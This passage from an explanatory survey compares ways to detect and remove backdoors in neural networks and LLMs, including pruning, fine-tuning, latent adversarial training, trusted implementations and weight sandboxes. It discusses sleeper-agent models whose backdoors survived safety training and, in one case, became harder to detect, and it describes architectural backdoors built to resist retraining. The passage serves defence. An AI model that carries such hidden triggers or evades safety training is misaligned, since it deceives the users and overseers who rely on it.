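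Detecting when a backdoor becomes active may be easier than finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect this in sleeper agents. Given a randomly chosen triggered case and a normal one, they rated the triggered case as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Like Briglia and colleagues' audit, these classifiers help only once the trigger has appeared.

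Someone with programming experience could run this kind of scanner without understanding how it works. But a clean result would not rule out the types of backdoor that the scanner misses, and a non-expert might not know which types those are.

### Repairing the weights

Pruning deletes units that seem to belong to the backdoor, often those that stay inactive on clean data. The BadNets road-sign model would be a good candidate for pruning because some of its units responded only to the sticker. If the backdoor shares units with the normal task, deleting them also reduces accuracy on clean data. The user needs enough clean data to tell which units matter, and must decide how many to remove.

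Pruning is less suited to removing architectural backdoors because their logic may contain no weights to delete. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* suggests that fine-grained pruning can disable simple backdoors with a single path, but not ones whose parts are spread across the network.

Fine-tuning is easier, and many users do it anyway. It removed or weakened some of the backdoors described earlier but barely affected TransTroj. Safety training may not help language models either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which three kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from sleeper agents. One kind, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect.

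More specialised training can work better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training, improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. The method in *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger, so that developers can use the description to repair or protect the model. Both methods require far more expertise.

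One of Langford and colleagues' architectural backdoors multiplies the network's output by zero whenever the trigger appears. The gradients are then zero, so the network learns nothing from examples that contain the trigger. Even a user who knows the trigger therefore can't repair the model by training it on such examples with the correct answers.

Retraining from scratch removes weight backdoors more reliably, but it also discards everything useful the model had learned. Few users could afford to retrain a large language model this way, and the QDoor paper warns that even a quantum circuit takes expertise to retrain well.

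### Replacing or isolating the architecture

A user can remove an architectural backdoor by loading the downloaded weights into a trusted implementation of the same architecture. This may not reduce accuracy. When Langford and colleagues trained networks with and without their backdoors from the same random starting point, the final weights were bit-for-bit identical, so they should work just as well in the clean architecture.

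A model with Bober-Irizar and colleagues' backdoor might perform slightly worse when its weights are loaded into a clean architecture, because the weights adapt to the backdoor's detector during training. A few rounds of fine-tuning would probably correct this. With Briglia and colleagues' attack, the standard architecture would have no place for the stored steering vector, so PyTorch would normally report an unexpected entry in the weights file. That warning could reveal that someone had changed the model.

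A user who can't replace the architecture can put a small trainable layer before the model and another after it, which Langford and colleagues call a weight sandbox. The first layer changes the input slightly, so the attacker's trigger no longer matches what the backdoor's detector is built to detect. The researchers report that the sandbox disrupted their backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but they describe the protection as partial. Their example changes each pixel's colour but not its position, so a detector based on a contrasting pattern instead of exact colours might still recognise the trigger.

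The table compares the repairs. Measurements of their cost in data and accuracy are hard to find, so the entries on cost are mostly general expectations:

| Repair | Weight backdoor | Architectural backdoor | Cost | Can a non-expert do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Sometimes removes it | Rarely removes it | Some clean data. Accuracy falls if the units are shared | Probably not without a ready-made tool |
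| Ordinary fine-tuning | Sometimes weakens it | Usually leaves it | Data for the user's task. Often improves accuracy on that task | Yes |
| Retraining from scratch | Removes it | Leaves it | The most data and computing power. Accuracy may fall if data are limited | For small models, with suitable tools |
| Trusted implementation | Leaves it | Removes it | No extra data. Little or no loss of accuracy expected | Yes, if a standard library includes the architecture |
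| Weight sandbox | Not designed for this | May disable it | Data to train two small layers. Small loss of accuracy reported | With some programming skill |

A user worried about both kinds of backdoor could take the architecture from a trusted library and train it from scratch. This would replace both the supplier's architecture and its weights, so the user would have little reason to download the model.

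For a non-expert, using a trusted implementation is the most practical protection against an architectural backdoor. With a standard model on Hugging Face, this can simply mean using an up-to-date version of Transformers and refusing remote code. Someone training a quantum circuit could avoid QTrojan's extra gates by using a data-encoding layer from PennyLane instead of a stranger's version. Neither option helps a user who wants a new design that no trusted library has adopted.
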